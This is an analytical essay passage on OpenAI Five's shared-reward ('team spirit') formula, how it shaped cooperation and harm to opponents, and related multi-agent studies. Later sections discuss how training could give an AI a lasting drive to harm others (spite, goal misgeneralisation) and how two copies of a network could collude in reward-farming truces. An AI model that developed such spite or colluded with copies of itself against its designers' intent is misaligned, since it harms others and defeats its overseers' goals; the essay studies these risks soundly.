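(0.36 + 0.2τ) / (1 − 0.8τ).

| Team spirit (τ) | Thief's gain from stealing the kill | Most a hero could give up to save a teammate |
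|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.80 |

At τ = 0, a hero already has some reason to save a teammate, because the zero-sum subtraction lowers its reward when the enemy gains. At τ = 1, it can give up nearly eight times as much reward to save a teammate and still gain overall. Training at a high team spirit should therefore produce fewer stolen kills and more rescues, as the developers said it did.

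### Other possible causes

The developers were comparing heroes early in training with heroes that had practised for much longer. To rescue a teammate, a hero has to notice the danger, get there in time and use the right ability, and a beginner can't do this however much of its teammate's reward it receives. OpenAI raised team spirit as the heroes improved, so rescues could have become more common because of either greater skill or higher team spirit.

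The time horizon also changed during training. A hero with a longer horizon has more reason to keep a teammate alive for the next fight, even if it is rewarded only for its own gold.

Some cooperation earned heroes reward at every value of τ, because even at τ = 0 each hero received the full reward for a tower and its own share of the reward for a joint kill.

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI's early agents at one stage preferred to keep all five heroes together in a single lane and fight anyone who came their way. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. The researchers call this a local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. For example, if one hero leaves to collect gold while the enemy stays in a group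 of five, its team may lose the next fight four against five.

OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving. In the final reward table, each second a hero spends in the wrong lane cancels the reward for gaining 25 gold. OpenAI later compared training with and without the assignments and found little difference, so they may not have been necessary.

Berner and colleagues don't give the value of team spirit when the heroes were crowding into one lane, so reward sharing may have contributed to the crowding. But group fighting did not simply increase with team spirit later on. Early in training, OpenAI Five prioritized large group fights over gathering resources. It won quickly if it got ahead, but it had no way to recover if it fell behind. Against Team Secret in August 2018, it won one game in 17 minutes and lost the other two in 39 and 49. In October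 it beat Team Lithium in two games that each lasted 48 minutes. The later agent still relied on group fights when it was ahead, but it avoided them and collected gold when it was behind. Team spirit had reached 1 by late November, so at some point the heroes were sharing more reward while choosing their fights more carefully.

OpenAI also trained an agent that it rewarded only for winning or losing. That agent's heroes coordinated in late fights too, so sharing the rewards for gold and kills wasn't essential to coordination, although the heroes still shared the reward for winning.

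To isolate the effect of team spirit on cooperation, OpenAI would have had to train two agents to the same high rating, one at τ = 0 and one at τ = 1, and count how often their heroes stole teammates' kills or saved teammates. It published no high-skill agent trained at τ = 0. Its small-scale comparison of fixed τ values measured how fast the agents learned, not cooperation.

Without that experiment, the case for team spirit is strongest for actions that leave one hero worse off and benefit only another, such as healing a carry or, in Jha and colleagues' experiment, sending numbers to teammates. OpenAI Five might well have learned to fight in groups and attack towers without team spirit.

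### Human teammates

The cooperation could also have depended on copies of the same network controlling all five heroes. OpenAI partly tested this by putting humans and AI heroes on the same team at the event where OpenAI Five beat OG. Humans were a new kind of partner for the network, because in training its copies had controlled every hero on a team, and the past versions used for variety had appeared only as opponents.

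OpenAI described the result as zero-shot transfer, in which a system handles a new task without training for it. The company had considered a mixed match for The International in August 2018 but assumed that the heroes would need special training. It was "very surprised this worked as well as it did".

Sheever's story of the bot that died for her comes from this match. She said the bot, which was playing the hero Viper, had tried to help her as if it were sure she knew what she was doing.

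Self-play could explain what Sheever saw. During training, every teammate ran the same network, so a teammate's charge into a fight was probably a good sign that the team could win it. Joining in would usually have helped. If Viper responded to a human's charge in the same way, it would have followed Sheever into a fight that no copy of itself would have started. Viper could also have misjudged the fight on its own, and her account is too short to tell which happened.

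Other testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by the AI heroes and learned from playing beside them. These favourable comments appear in the company's own announcement, and players might enjoy having any very strong teammate. A hero that wins its own fights helps the humans on its team even if it ignores them. The 99.4% win rate in the later public games doesn't measure teamwork with humans either, because it comes from competitive play.

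The match shows that the heroes could be useful without four copies of themselves as teammates. They could still see what their human teammates were doing, and training with random line-ups and items had given them practice with many kinds of teams. To measure how much they relied on familiar partners, OpenAI would have had to compare how they played with humans and with equally skilled copies, against the same opponents.

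### Experiments that varied the sharing

Later researchers tested different degrees of reward sharing in much simpler games, where they could repeat the training several times. Several used versions of a game called Cleanup. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A cleaner is roughly like a Dota support, because its work mostly benefits others.

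Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents in three pairs. Each agent's reward combined its own reward, its pair's average and the average of all six, with weights adding up to 1. They called this set of weights a credo. Without the pair's average, the formula is the same as OpenAI's blend before the zero-sum subtraction, and the weight on the six agents' average is team spirit. They tried 21 combinations and trained each one eight times. These four show the main pattern:

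| Weight on own reward | Weight on pair's average | Weight on average of all six | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Completely selfish agents did worst, but agents with a team spirit of 0.8, Rerun's final value, earned 33% more than agents that shared all their rewards.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. With full sharing, they usually settled into four cleaners and two apple pickers. With slightly less sharing, they settled into two cleaners, who were enough to keep the river clean, and four pickers. In the last combination, which put more weight on each agent's own reward, fewer than two agents cleaned full time and fewer apples grew.

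Full sharing still rewarded the right behavior. If a surplus cleaner had switched to picking apples, it would have raised the average reward for all six agents, and so its own. But it would have received only one-sixth of each apple's value, compared with one-third at a team spirit of 0.8. Radke and colleagues suspect that this weaker signal made it harder for the agents to learn which of their actions helped, the same problem that led OpenAI to start with a low team spirit. They didn't test this explanation separately.

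They also point to a similar, earlier result from Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), who studied groups with a single shared task. A cooperative group did best when its members kept some preferences of their own about how to do the task.

Sharing all rewards within a smaller group can have a similar benefit. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, found that six Cleanup agents earned more as two teams of three or three teams of two than as one team of six. Agents shared rewards equally, but only with their teammates. With the smaller teams, the six agents again tended to split into two cleaners and four pickers.

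The same paper also tested 30 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent could pay a cost, *c*, to give its partner a larger benefit, *b*. If an agent doesn't know whether its next partner will be a teammate, cooperating pays only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least

2*c* / (*b* + *c*).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, agents benefit from cooperating only if the chance of being paired with a teammate is at least one in three. In five teams of six, the chance was only one in five, so they shouldn't have benefited. They still learned to cooperate with both teammates and outsiders, even though they could see which team each partner belonged to. When the benefit was only 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else.

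Radke and colleagues saw the same spread of cooperation in their work on credo and suggested that success with teammates had reinforced a general habit of cooperating. Trained agents can therefore be more cooperative than their reward justifies, so it is risky to infer how OpenAI Five would have behaved at τ = 0 from the reward formula alone.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much of its own reward an agent can keep before cooperation breaks down. They first trained agents without sharing, to give them every chance to become selfish, and then increased the sharing in stages. They did five training runs for each game. The threshold was the largest share an agent could keep while the group still did about as well as at the best setting.

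They found thresholds in two games for seven agents. One was a version of Cleanup. In the other, Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents strip a patch, and never grow back once the patch is empty. The last column converts the thresholds into team spirit for a group of seven:

| Game | Share of own reward kept | Own reward relative to one other agent's | Equivalent team spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
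| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 times | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Cleanup | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 times | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The change could be sudden. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share that agents kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned full-time, picking no apples, and received part of the reward for the apples the others picked.

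Sharing beyond the threshold brought no further improvement. The Cleanup group earned 4,613 at the threshold and about 4,300 with slightly more sharing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Willis and colleagues then trained new agents that knew the games but had never met other players. In both games, these agents did best at the threshold, ahead of those that shared everything. Willis and colleagues, like Radke and colleagues, think a stronger individual reward may have made learning easier. Rerun's final ratio of 2.25 falls within the range for Cleanup, but the games are too different for this to be more than a coincidence.

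The threshold depends heavily on the game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that dilemmas that look alike can need very different amounts of reward sharing. With many participants, agents may have to share almost all of their reward.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help at all. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent earns more in the long run by eating green ones, because its neighbours will later eat the new ones and share the reward. Agents that began with all five players rarely discovered this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time learned it without sharing any rewards. They cooperated because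 they had learned about a delayed benefit, and a longer horizon and more skill could have produced teamwork in Dota the same way.

None of these games had an enemy team, and each agent in Willis and colleagues' experiments trained its own network. OpenAI Five's shared network learned from all five heroes at once, which may have made fully shared reward easier to learn from. The studies therefore can't establish the best value of team spirit for Dota, but they show that sharing reward can cause cooperation, and that full sharing can be worse than partial sharing even when only the group's total reward matters.

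OpenAI gave all five heroes the same team spirit, although a carry and a support do different jobs. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) instead let agents adjust their own credo as they learned. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why different settings can help with a small mathematical example in which two agents each choose a number. The team does best if the numbers are a certain distance apart and centred on zero. Each agent also follows a mix of two other goals, one favouring numbers near +1 and the other near −1.

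If both agents use the same mix, the best possible team score is −1.5625. Giving them different mixes raises it to −1.5, but swapping those mixes lowers it to −1.75. A Dota team might also benefit from different values of team spirit for its carry and its support, but only if each hero got the right one. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning such settings automatically. People choose the balance of goals for the team, and the training algorithm adjusts each agent's balance according to how it affects the team's result.

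## What the reward and the games show about opponents

OpenAI Five killed enemy heroes, destroyed enemy buildings and drove opponents away from gold. Any good Dota team does this, so we can't tell from the harm alone what produced it. There are three possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm: hurting opponents helps to win | Heroes attack when this improves their chances and stop when it doesn't | Training on wins alone; forecasts of winning during fights |
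| Reward-driven harm: the shaped reward pays for hurting opponents even when it doesn't help to win | Heroes chase kills or hold opponents down at no benefit to their chances, or at a cost to them | Replays; retraining with different reward weights |
| Hostility beyond the game: the network values harm to opponents for itself | The network would hurt others where there was no match to win | Tests outside Dota 2 |

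OpenAI mostly rewarded events that help a team to win, so the first two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only when an attack is useless or counterproductive. The matches can't test for hostility beyond the game, because the network could only choose actions in Dota 2.

### The price of hurting an enemy

Each enemy's raw reward has a weight of −1/5 in a hero's final reward at every value of team spirit (τ), so raising τ never made an enemy's loss more valuable to a hero. It did reduce the weight of the hero's own losses, so a hero gave up less reward when it took losses to hurt an enemy.

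Suppose a hero gives up an amount *c* of its own raw reward, and this costs the enemy team a total of *h*. The hero's final reward changes by

*h*/5 − *c*(1 − 0.8τ),

so the attack pays if

*h*/*c* > 5 − 4τ.

The table sets this beside the earlier rule for helping teammates.

| Team spirit (τ) | Enemy loss needed for each unit of cost | Teammates' gain needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
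| 0 | 5 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When τ is below 1, an enemy's loss raises a hero's final reward more than a teammate's equal gain does. Suppose one of Rerun's heroes, late in training at τ = 0.8, can give up 100 gold to keep two enemies from collecting 100 gold each. Doing so raises its final reward by 0.024. Giving up the same 100 gold so that two teammates can collect 100 each lowers its final reward by 0.024. The team's combined reward rises by 0.6 in both cases.

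A low team spirit therefore tilted the heroes' incentives towards obstructing enemies rather than helping teammates. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since it gave a different reason for starting team spirit low, and nobody measured whether the heroes' play reflected it. At τ = 1 the tilt disappears, and hurting an enemy raises a hero's reward exactly when it raises the team's combined reward.

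### Whether this counts as spite

Spite means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's, with no further gain. Measured in raw reward, the hero that gives up 100 gold to obstruct two enemies is acting spitefully. W. D. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives resembles the rule for helping teammates, and in 1970 he extended his rule to spite by allowing relatedness to be negative. An enemy's relatedness to a hero would then be −1/(5 − 4τ), which runs from −0.2 at τ = 0 to −1 at τ = 1.

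The hero also benefits when enemies have less gold, because they buy weaker items and lose more fights. Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, so anything that lowers the enemy's chance of winning raises the hero's team's chance by the same amount. A player who wanted only to win would therefore make the same choices as one who wanted only the enemy to lose.

Finding spite in such a game would require a choice in which hurting the enemy made the hero's own team less likely to win. The shaped reward could in principle produce such choices, because it counts gold, health and deaths as well as the result. For example, an enemy support that dies loses 1 of raw reward whether the game is close or already decided, apart from the scaling for game time.

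### Two teams farming in peace

OpenAI introduced the subtraction to prevent truces in which both teams collect reward. A longer truce than the one described earlier shows how strong the incentive to cooperate could be.

Suppose the teams stop fighting 20 minutes into a game, and each hero spends the next ten minutes collecting 300 gold and 300 experience a minute from creeps. After scaling for game time, each of the ten heroes earns about 6.8 of raw reward. Destroying an undamaged ancient to win at the 20-minute mark also earns 6.8 per hero, but only for the five winners. Without the subtraction, and ignoring discounting, ten minutes without fighting would earn the two teams twice as much reward as finishing the game, and they could still finish it afterwards.

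With the subtraction, the truce is worth nothing to anyone, while the win is worth 6.8 to each winner and −6.8 to each loser. The reward for winning already set the teams against each other, and the subtraction extended this to gold, experience and health, which both teams could otherwise have gained at the same time.

The subtraction is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted an agent that liked hurting people, because its purpose was to stop two copies of one network from colluding. As a side effect, it rewarded the agent for every enemy setback, useful or not, at a fifth of its value.

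The subtraction didn't make the agent fight all the time, either. Later versions of OpenAI Five avoided fights and gathered gold when they were behind. That fits instrumental harm, but losing a fight also lowers the shaped reward, so reward-driven harm would lead to the same restraint.

### Why killing carried a penalty

The penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero looks like a deterrent, but it only trimmed a reward that was already large. For the lone kill worked through earlier, the killer's final reward breaks down as follows:

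| Source | τ = 0 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and experience | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| Penalty for the kill | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| Victim's penalty for dying | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.56 |

The victim's loss adds 0.20 to the killer's reward at every value of τ. That is 10% of the killer's total at τ = 0 and 36% at τ = 1, because the rest of the killer's reward shrinks as τ rises.

A kill that brought no gold or experience would isolate the reward for harm itself. Leaving out changes in health, the killer would lose 0.40 at a team spirit (τ) of 0, lose 0.016 at τ = 0.8, and gain 0.08 at τ = 1. The loss becomes a gain at about τ = 0.83. So the shaped reward discouraged killing for its own sake over most of the range, but the agent that beat OG trained under a reward that very slightly favoured it. Real kills normally bring some gold and experience, which would far outweigh an amount this small.

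OpenAI's clearest reward for obstruction is the 0.15 for a deny, since the main point of a deny is to deprive the enemy of gold. Human players deny creeps too, because it helps them win their lane, but OpenAI Five would have received the bonus even in a game where the lost gold no longer mattered.

### Fighting without a reward for fighting

Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone, and it still learned to coordinate fights. This suggests that the rewards for kills and wounds were not the only source of the agent's aggression. They had lengthened its time horizon to an hour, compared with 180 seconds for the standard agent in the comparison. With an hour's horizon, a win 45 minutes away keeps a little under half its weight; at 180 seconds, it would have had practically none.

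This agent received no reward for damaging or killing enemies, or for enemies losing gold, so those fights must have arisen because fighting helps to win.

OpenAI had run a similar experiment on its earlier program for one-against-one games. When trained only on winning or losing, that program learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. OpenAI described 70 as the level of semi-professional players. These ratings are on a different scale from those for teams of five.

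These experiments show that competition alone can produce fighting, but the shaped reward may still have made OpenAI Five more aggressive. Testing this would require comparing a win-only agent with a shaped agent of equal skill, to see how often each killed enemies without improving its chances of winning. Berner and colleagues report no such counts, and their win-only agent's rating of 155 is far below the 254 of the agent that beat OG.

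### Kills in lost games

The best evidence that the reward did harm comes from the two defeats at The International in August 2018. In the match against paiN Gaming, OpenAI Five got more kills than the humans but gradually lost its towers, according to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018). Synced (2018) also reported that the program had more kills and slightly more gold and other resources in the middle of the game, but failed to exploit this lead.

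OpenAI's developers evidently suspected that the reward was part of the problem. After that defeat, Filip Wolski of OpenAI said in The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) that the team had lowered the intermediate rewards, such as those for killing heroes and gaining gold, hoping the program would concentrate more on winning.

In the next day's game, The Register found the program more aggressive than before, with heroes banding together to chase enemies. It led by 9 kills to 4 early on but lost. That isn't what the diagnosis would predict, but one game isn't enough to tell whether the lower rewards worked. A day is very little time to retrain a network of this size, and the opponents and line-ups had changed too.

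The reduction may also have been temporary, since the final reward table gives gold and hero kills the same weights that OpenAI published earlier in 2018. The time scaling did change, and it no longer shrank the reward for winning. That change could have made the same correction permanently.

A simpler explanation for the defeats is that the program fell behind on gold and towers, which were rewarded along with kills. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) reports that the bots kept pace on kills but rarely matched the humans on gold, and struggled when they had to move around the map and complete objectives. An agent that had learned to collect shaped reward at the expense of winning should have done well on gold and towers. A tier-one tower gives each hero a reward of 2.25, more than even a completely selfish killer receives for the lone kill in the example.

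The program made other mistakes that had no obvious benefit. Against paiN, its heroes lingered outside the lair of the monster Roshan and sometimes cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. It seems to have lost the game despite winning fights because it was bad at long-term strategy. The shaped reward may have contributed by making fighting easier to learn than strategy, since a kill earns reward immediately while a good plan earns it much later.

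### The chase in the first game against OG

In this game, most of OpenAI Five's heroes left a tier-two tower that was about to fall and chased its defenders. A person watching might think the heroes preferred hurting opponents to reaching their goal.

The reward makes this look much less strange. Each hero gets 3 for such a tower, but only 1 of that comes when it falls. The tower was nearly destroyed, so the attackers had already earned most of the other 2. They would all receive the rest no matter who struck the last blow, so a hero lost nothing by leaving unless its absence saved the tower. The chase apparently didn't save it, since the screenshot of the scene in Berner and colleagues' paper shows the moments before the tower fell.

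Suppose chasing gave the team a 40% chance of the lone kill in the earlier example. At τ = 1, and before scaling for game time, that chance would add about 0.22 to each hero's expected reward. Chasing would then be a net gain as long as it raised the risk of losing the tower's final reward of 1 by less than about 22 percentage points. It also made sense for winning the game, because defenders can't protect a tower while they are running away, or the next one if they are dead.

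The chase is therefore consistent with both instrumental and reward-driven harm. The program's forecast of its chance of winning could help distinguish them. If the forecast fell as the heroes ran off, that would suggest they were giving up a better move. Berner and colleagues published the forecast for the whole game but discuss only two moments, about 5 and 18 minutes in.

The later of those moments suggests that the harm was instrumental. At roughly 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row. With the forecast at 95%, its heroes then regrouped in the middle lane and used the advantage to attack the enemy base rather than look for more kills.

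Kill counts were also a poor guide to how the program rated its position. After 18 minutes, OG had 19 kills to OpenAI Five's 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). The Game Haus (2019) described OG as dominant at about that time and reported that OG's players asked to see a new forecast.

The Game Haus also singled out a fight in which OpenAI Five's Crystal Maiden, surrounded and with less than 10% of her health, cast her most powerful spell as her teammates arrived. OpenAI Five got three kills and lost one hero. If each death had the same value as the lone kill in the example, every hero on her team would gain 1.12 at τ = 1. The team also came out well ahead in wealth. This was a good trade under any of the explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

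Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained a model on the agent's internal memory and found evidence that the agent planned subgoals minutes before the heroes carried them out. Berner and colleagues describe forecasts of victory, wealth and enemy buildings. A forecast of kills would be more useful here because it could show whether heroes were planning to kill enemies when their forecast of winning gave them no reason to.

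### Whether the program dragged out won games

The best test of whether the reward led OpenAI Five to harm its opponents would be a game it had effectively won but not yet finished, because the shaped reward gave it some incentive to delay finishing.

Under the training settings of the agent that beat OG, with a time horizon of 840 seconds, a team that is certain to win at the 20-minute mark would lose about 0.55 in reward per hero by delaying the win for a minute, because of the discount and the shrinking reward for the ancient. Waiting would still be worthwhile if each hero collected about 270 more gold in that minute than the average enemy. At 40 minutes, each would need to collect about 570 more. A team that has trapped its opponents in their base might manage this. But each percentage point by which the delay lowers the chance of winning takes away another 0.1 or so, so even a small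 added risk of losing could make waiting the worse choice.

Berner and colleagues list 19 wins against human teams at the main events and private matches, nine of them by surrender. The other ten lasted between 17 and 49 minutes, and eight of those were shorter than the 45 minutes that OpenAI gave as typical for an evenly matched game. The second game against OG took under 21 minutes. These results suggest that OpenAI Five did not habitually prolong games against beaten opponents.

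Game length is a crude measure, however. The first game against OG continued for about 20 minutes after the forecast reached 95%. OG may have defended well, or OpenAI Five may have spent some of that time collecting gold it didn't need. Someone could check by searching the replays OpenAI released for moments when the heroes could have finished the game safely but didn't.

### Reports of cruelty and taunting

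The match reports in The Register and PC Gamer, OpenAI's own accounts, and Berner and colleagues' paper don't describe any kill as pointless or any game as prolonged to torment an opponent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* described carefully calculated fights that heroes often survived with very little health. Because thousands of people played against the program, the absence of complaints is some evidence that it didn't harm opponents needlessly. But journalists were reporting on who won, and nobody is known to have searched the public games for needless harm.

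In these reports, only the humans deliberately tormented their opponents. PC Gamer said that both teams at The International spent some time "griefing" the bots by trapping them in situations they lacked the skills to escape.

Some journalists described the program as taunting its opponents. Kotaku Australia's *Dota 2 Pros Play Bots, Get Wrecked* said in August 2018 that the bots were "talking plenty of smack", and The Register wrote that they boasted of an 80% chance of beating OG. The boast was the win forecast, an output that OpenAI had added in June 2018 to study what the network was predicting, and the smack talk was probably the same thing. Descriptions of the network's available actions mention moving, attacking, casting spells and using items, but not writing messages. The program also announced poor odds, giving its team a 2.9% chance before the one game it lost in that August match.

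Other odd behaviour also had ordinary causes. OpenAI Five sometimes dropped several wards on the same spot, which could look like showing off. In a Reddit question session run by nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, a colleague suggested that the heroes were making room for other items. OpenAI had traced an earlier habit of dropping wards in the direction the heroes were walking to the network's design, which used one output to choose both where to walk and where to place a ward.

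OpenAI attributes the constant attacks in the early matches to the extra couriers. The steady supply of healing items they delivered would make attacking more effective without making harm to opponents any more valuable.

### An enemy only for one game

In self-play, the same network controlled both teams. Each time one hero killed another, training could update the same parameters to make the killer's actions more likely and the victim's mistakes less likely.

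OpenAI Five didn't treat any hero as a permanent enemy either. OpenAI picked the line-ups at random, so with a pool of 17 heroes, any hero would be a teammate in about a quarter of another hero's games and an opponent in about three in ten. The network received an input indicating whether each unit on the map was on its team, and it used the same parameters to process the abilities and items of allies and enemies. Always treating the hero Sniper as an enemy, for example, would have been a handicap whenever Sniper was on its side.

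The listed inputs don't indicate whether a human controls a hero, so the network couldn't directly identify human players. It could in principle have recognized a human style of play, but it trained without human players, so it couldn't learn a separate response to them.

The mixed match in April 2019 tested this in practice. OpenAI set Sheever and Blitz against two other commentators, Capitalist and ODPixel, and gave each pair three AI teammates. On each side, the network helped two humans against two others and fought three copies of itself. Later that month, 18,689 people played the public version of this cooperative mode, more than the 15,019 who played against the program, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

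The network's hostility therefore depended on team assignment, and any opponent could become a teammate in a new game. This is evidence against a grudge towards humans or particular heroes. The network may still have been generally ready to hurt whoever was the enemy, as training rewarded it for doing.

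## Whether competitive training carries over outside the game

OpenAI Five's matches can't show whether the network was hostile outside the game. Every match, including the one with mixed teams of humans and AI heroes, had a winner and a loser, and OpenAI published no test in which both teams could gain. Evidence therefore has to come from other systems, and very little of it directly measures harm to opponents.

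### The missing test

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cooperation brings no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. Refusing to spare an opponent in such a game is therefore not evidence of hostility. To detect hostility, researchers need a game in which sparing an opponent either does a team no harm or benefits both teams.

OpenAI's reward formula would need only one change. Instead of subtracting the enemy team's average reward, *E*, the training system would multiply it by an adjustable weight, λ, and add it:

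rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄ + λ*E*.

At λ = −1, the reward is the same as the original. At 0, a hero gains nothing from an enemy's loss, and at +1, both teams gain when either does.

Suppose the modified game lasts ten minutes and gives each team its own creeps. Buildings and victory earn nothing, and killing a hero brings the killer no gold, experience or penalty. Leaving out changes in health and the victim's lost farming time, a kill then affects reward only through the victim's penalty of 1 for dying. With the same income as in the ten-minute truce described earlier, the rewards would be:

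| λ | Each hero's reward when its team kills an enemy | Each hero's reward for ten minutes of peaceful farming |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.8 |
| +1 | −0.2 | 13.6 |

Researchers couldn't test for hostility just by putting the finished network into this game. The network never received its reward as an input, so with fixed parameters it would go on killing enemies at λ = +1 because it couldn't detect that the payoffs had changed.

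The researchers would have to keep training the network under the new reward and count its kills as training went on. They would also need a control, such as a network that had learned to fight equally well against neutral monsters. Even if the original network took longer than the control to stop killing, the cause might be habit. To test for a more general drive, the researchers could add an unfamiliar way of doing harm, such as an item that destroys an opponent's gold but slightly disadvantages its user. Once the network had learned what the item did, and until training discouraged its use, a drive to lower the other team's score might lead the network to use it, whereas a habit of attacking heroes wouldn't.

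The opponents' behaviour also matters, because it helps distinguish spite from retaliation. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes two relevant animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner had got it. The chimpanzees seemed to be punishing theft, while the capuchins seemed to be acting out of spite. A Dota version could use scripted opponents that attack first, others that never attack, and others that never attack but are richer. If the network killed only the attackers, self-defence would be enough to explain the killings.

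### Why a drive to harm might persist

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* how training could produce an AI that wants to harm others. They define spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. By this definition, an agent can be spiteful even when it loses nothing by causing harm.

Their most relevant argument concerns proxies, which are things an agent learns to pursue because they accompanied reward in training. For OpenAI Five, "lower the enemy's score" would have been an excellent proxy, because the zero-sum subtraction rewarded it and it usually helped to win as well. A network that had learned to hurt enemies whenever possible, even when it didn't help, might have lost little reward. If someone then changed the goal, the network might go on hurting enemies. Researchers call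 this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Macé and colleagues also describe spite towards particular groups. They suggest it could arise when agents train in groups and either compete for scarce resources or succeed based on how their group does relative to others. OpenAI Five's training had all of these features. They also describe spite arising from imitating vengeful humans, but this doesn't apply to OpenAI Five because it didn't train on human games.

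Whether such a proxy would last depends on how training shapes goals. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities: early proxies may become a lasting goal that the AI then protects, or early history may matter little and the final goal may mostly reflect the reward itself. In the second case, a reward for beating others could lead directly to spite. To reduce the risk, they suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, judging agents by their absolute scores, and rewarding agents for benefiting others, which team spirit does only within a team.

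This argument is theoretical. Macé and colleagues say they aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, and they want concrete tests for it.

### Why it might not

OpenAI Five's inputs and actions existed only in Dota, so the network could not act outside the game. Carry-over could therefore matter only in modified versions of Dota or in more general systems trained in a similar way.

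Even inside the game, OpenAI Five may not have learned anything as general as spite. Macé and colleagues note that an agent is more likely to develop proxies based on others' preferences when it can observe those preferences. OpenAI Five could observe an enemy's health and position, and it didn't need to work out the enemy's goal because every enemy in training was trying to beat it. It could therefore have learned to reduce enemies' health without learning to frustrate their preferences.

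A language model's behaviour can look like a general disposition but depend on a cue, such as the names of the options in a game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the researchers changed the payoffs or the description of the task. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

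Hostility could depend on a cue in the same way, which is only partly reassuring. A general system might stop attacking when nothing resembles a contest, then start again in a negotiation that looks like one.

### Training with changing loyalties

Baker (2020), who worked at OpenAI, came closer to testing whether training carries over in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. He trained agents while constantly changing how they shared rewards, then tested them in games where each agent kept only its own reward.

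At the start of each training game, Baker divided the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own and its group members' rewards, with random weights that added up to 1. OpenAI's blend is a special case of this formula. Baker's agents also received noisy information about the weights, which might not show whether two agents shared rewards. In the main experiments no weight was negative, so the agents, unlike OpenAI Five, never earned reward directly from another agent's loss.

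In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents each received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and the other lost 2. Agents trained only on their own reward learned to always defect. Agents trained with random reward sharing learned to cooperate, and they kept cooperating in the test, when neither shared in the other's reward. When training included uncertainty, they also learned to defect more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

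In a variation especially relevant to OpenAI Five, Baker made reward sharing nearly all-or-nothing and told the agents exactly who shared with whom. Reciprocity never emerged. A likely reason is that agents who always know whether they face a friend or a rival don't need to judge others by their behaviour. OpenAI Five's heroes were in that position, because their inputs identified their teammates. Nothing in their training would have prepared them to respond to an opponent willing to cooperate, so they might have seemed hostile when they only lacked the skill.

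In Baker's survival game, Oasis, three agents could attack one another, and there was only enough food for two. An agent earned 1 for each step it stayed alive and lost a large amount when it died. Agents trained selfishly fought inefficiently, and deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. After training with random, uncertain reward sharing, fewer agents died, and two of them often ganged up on the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game.

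Sharing rewards in training led agents to form alliances that excluded an outsider, even though no agents shared rewards in the test. But food was scarce, which gave the allied pair a practical reason to attack the outsider. Repeating the test with enough food for all three would show whether the pair still attacked without that reason.

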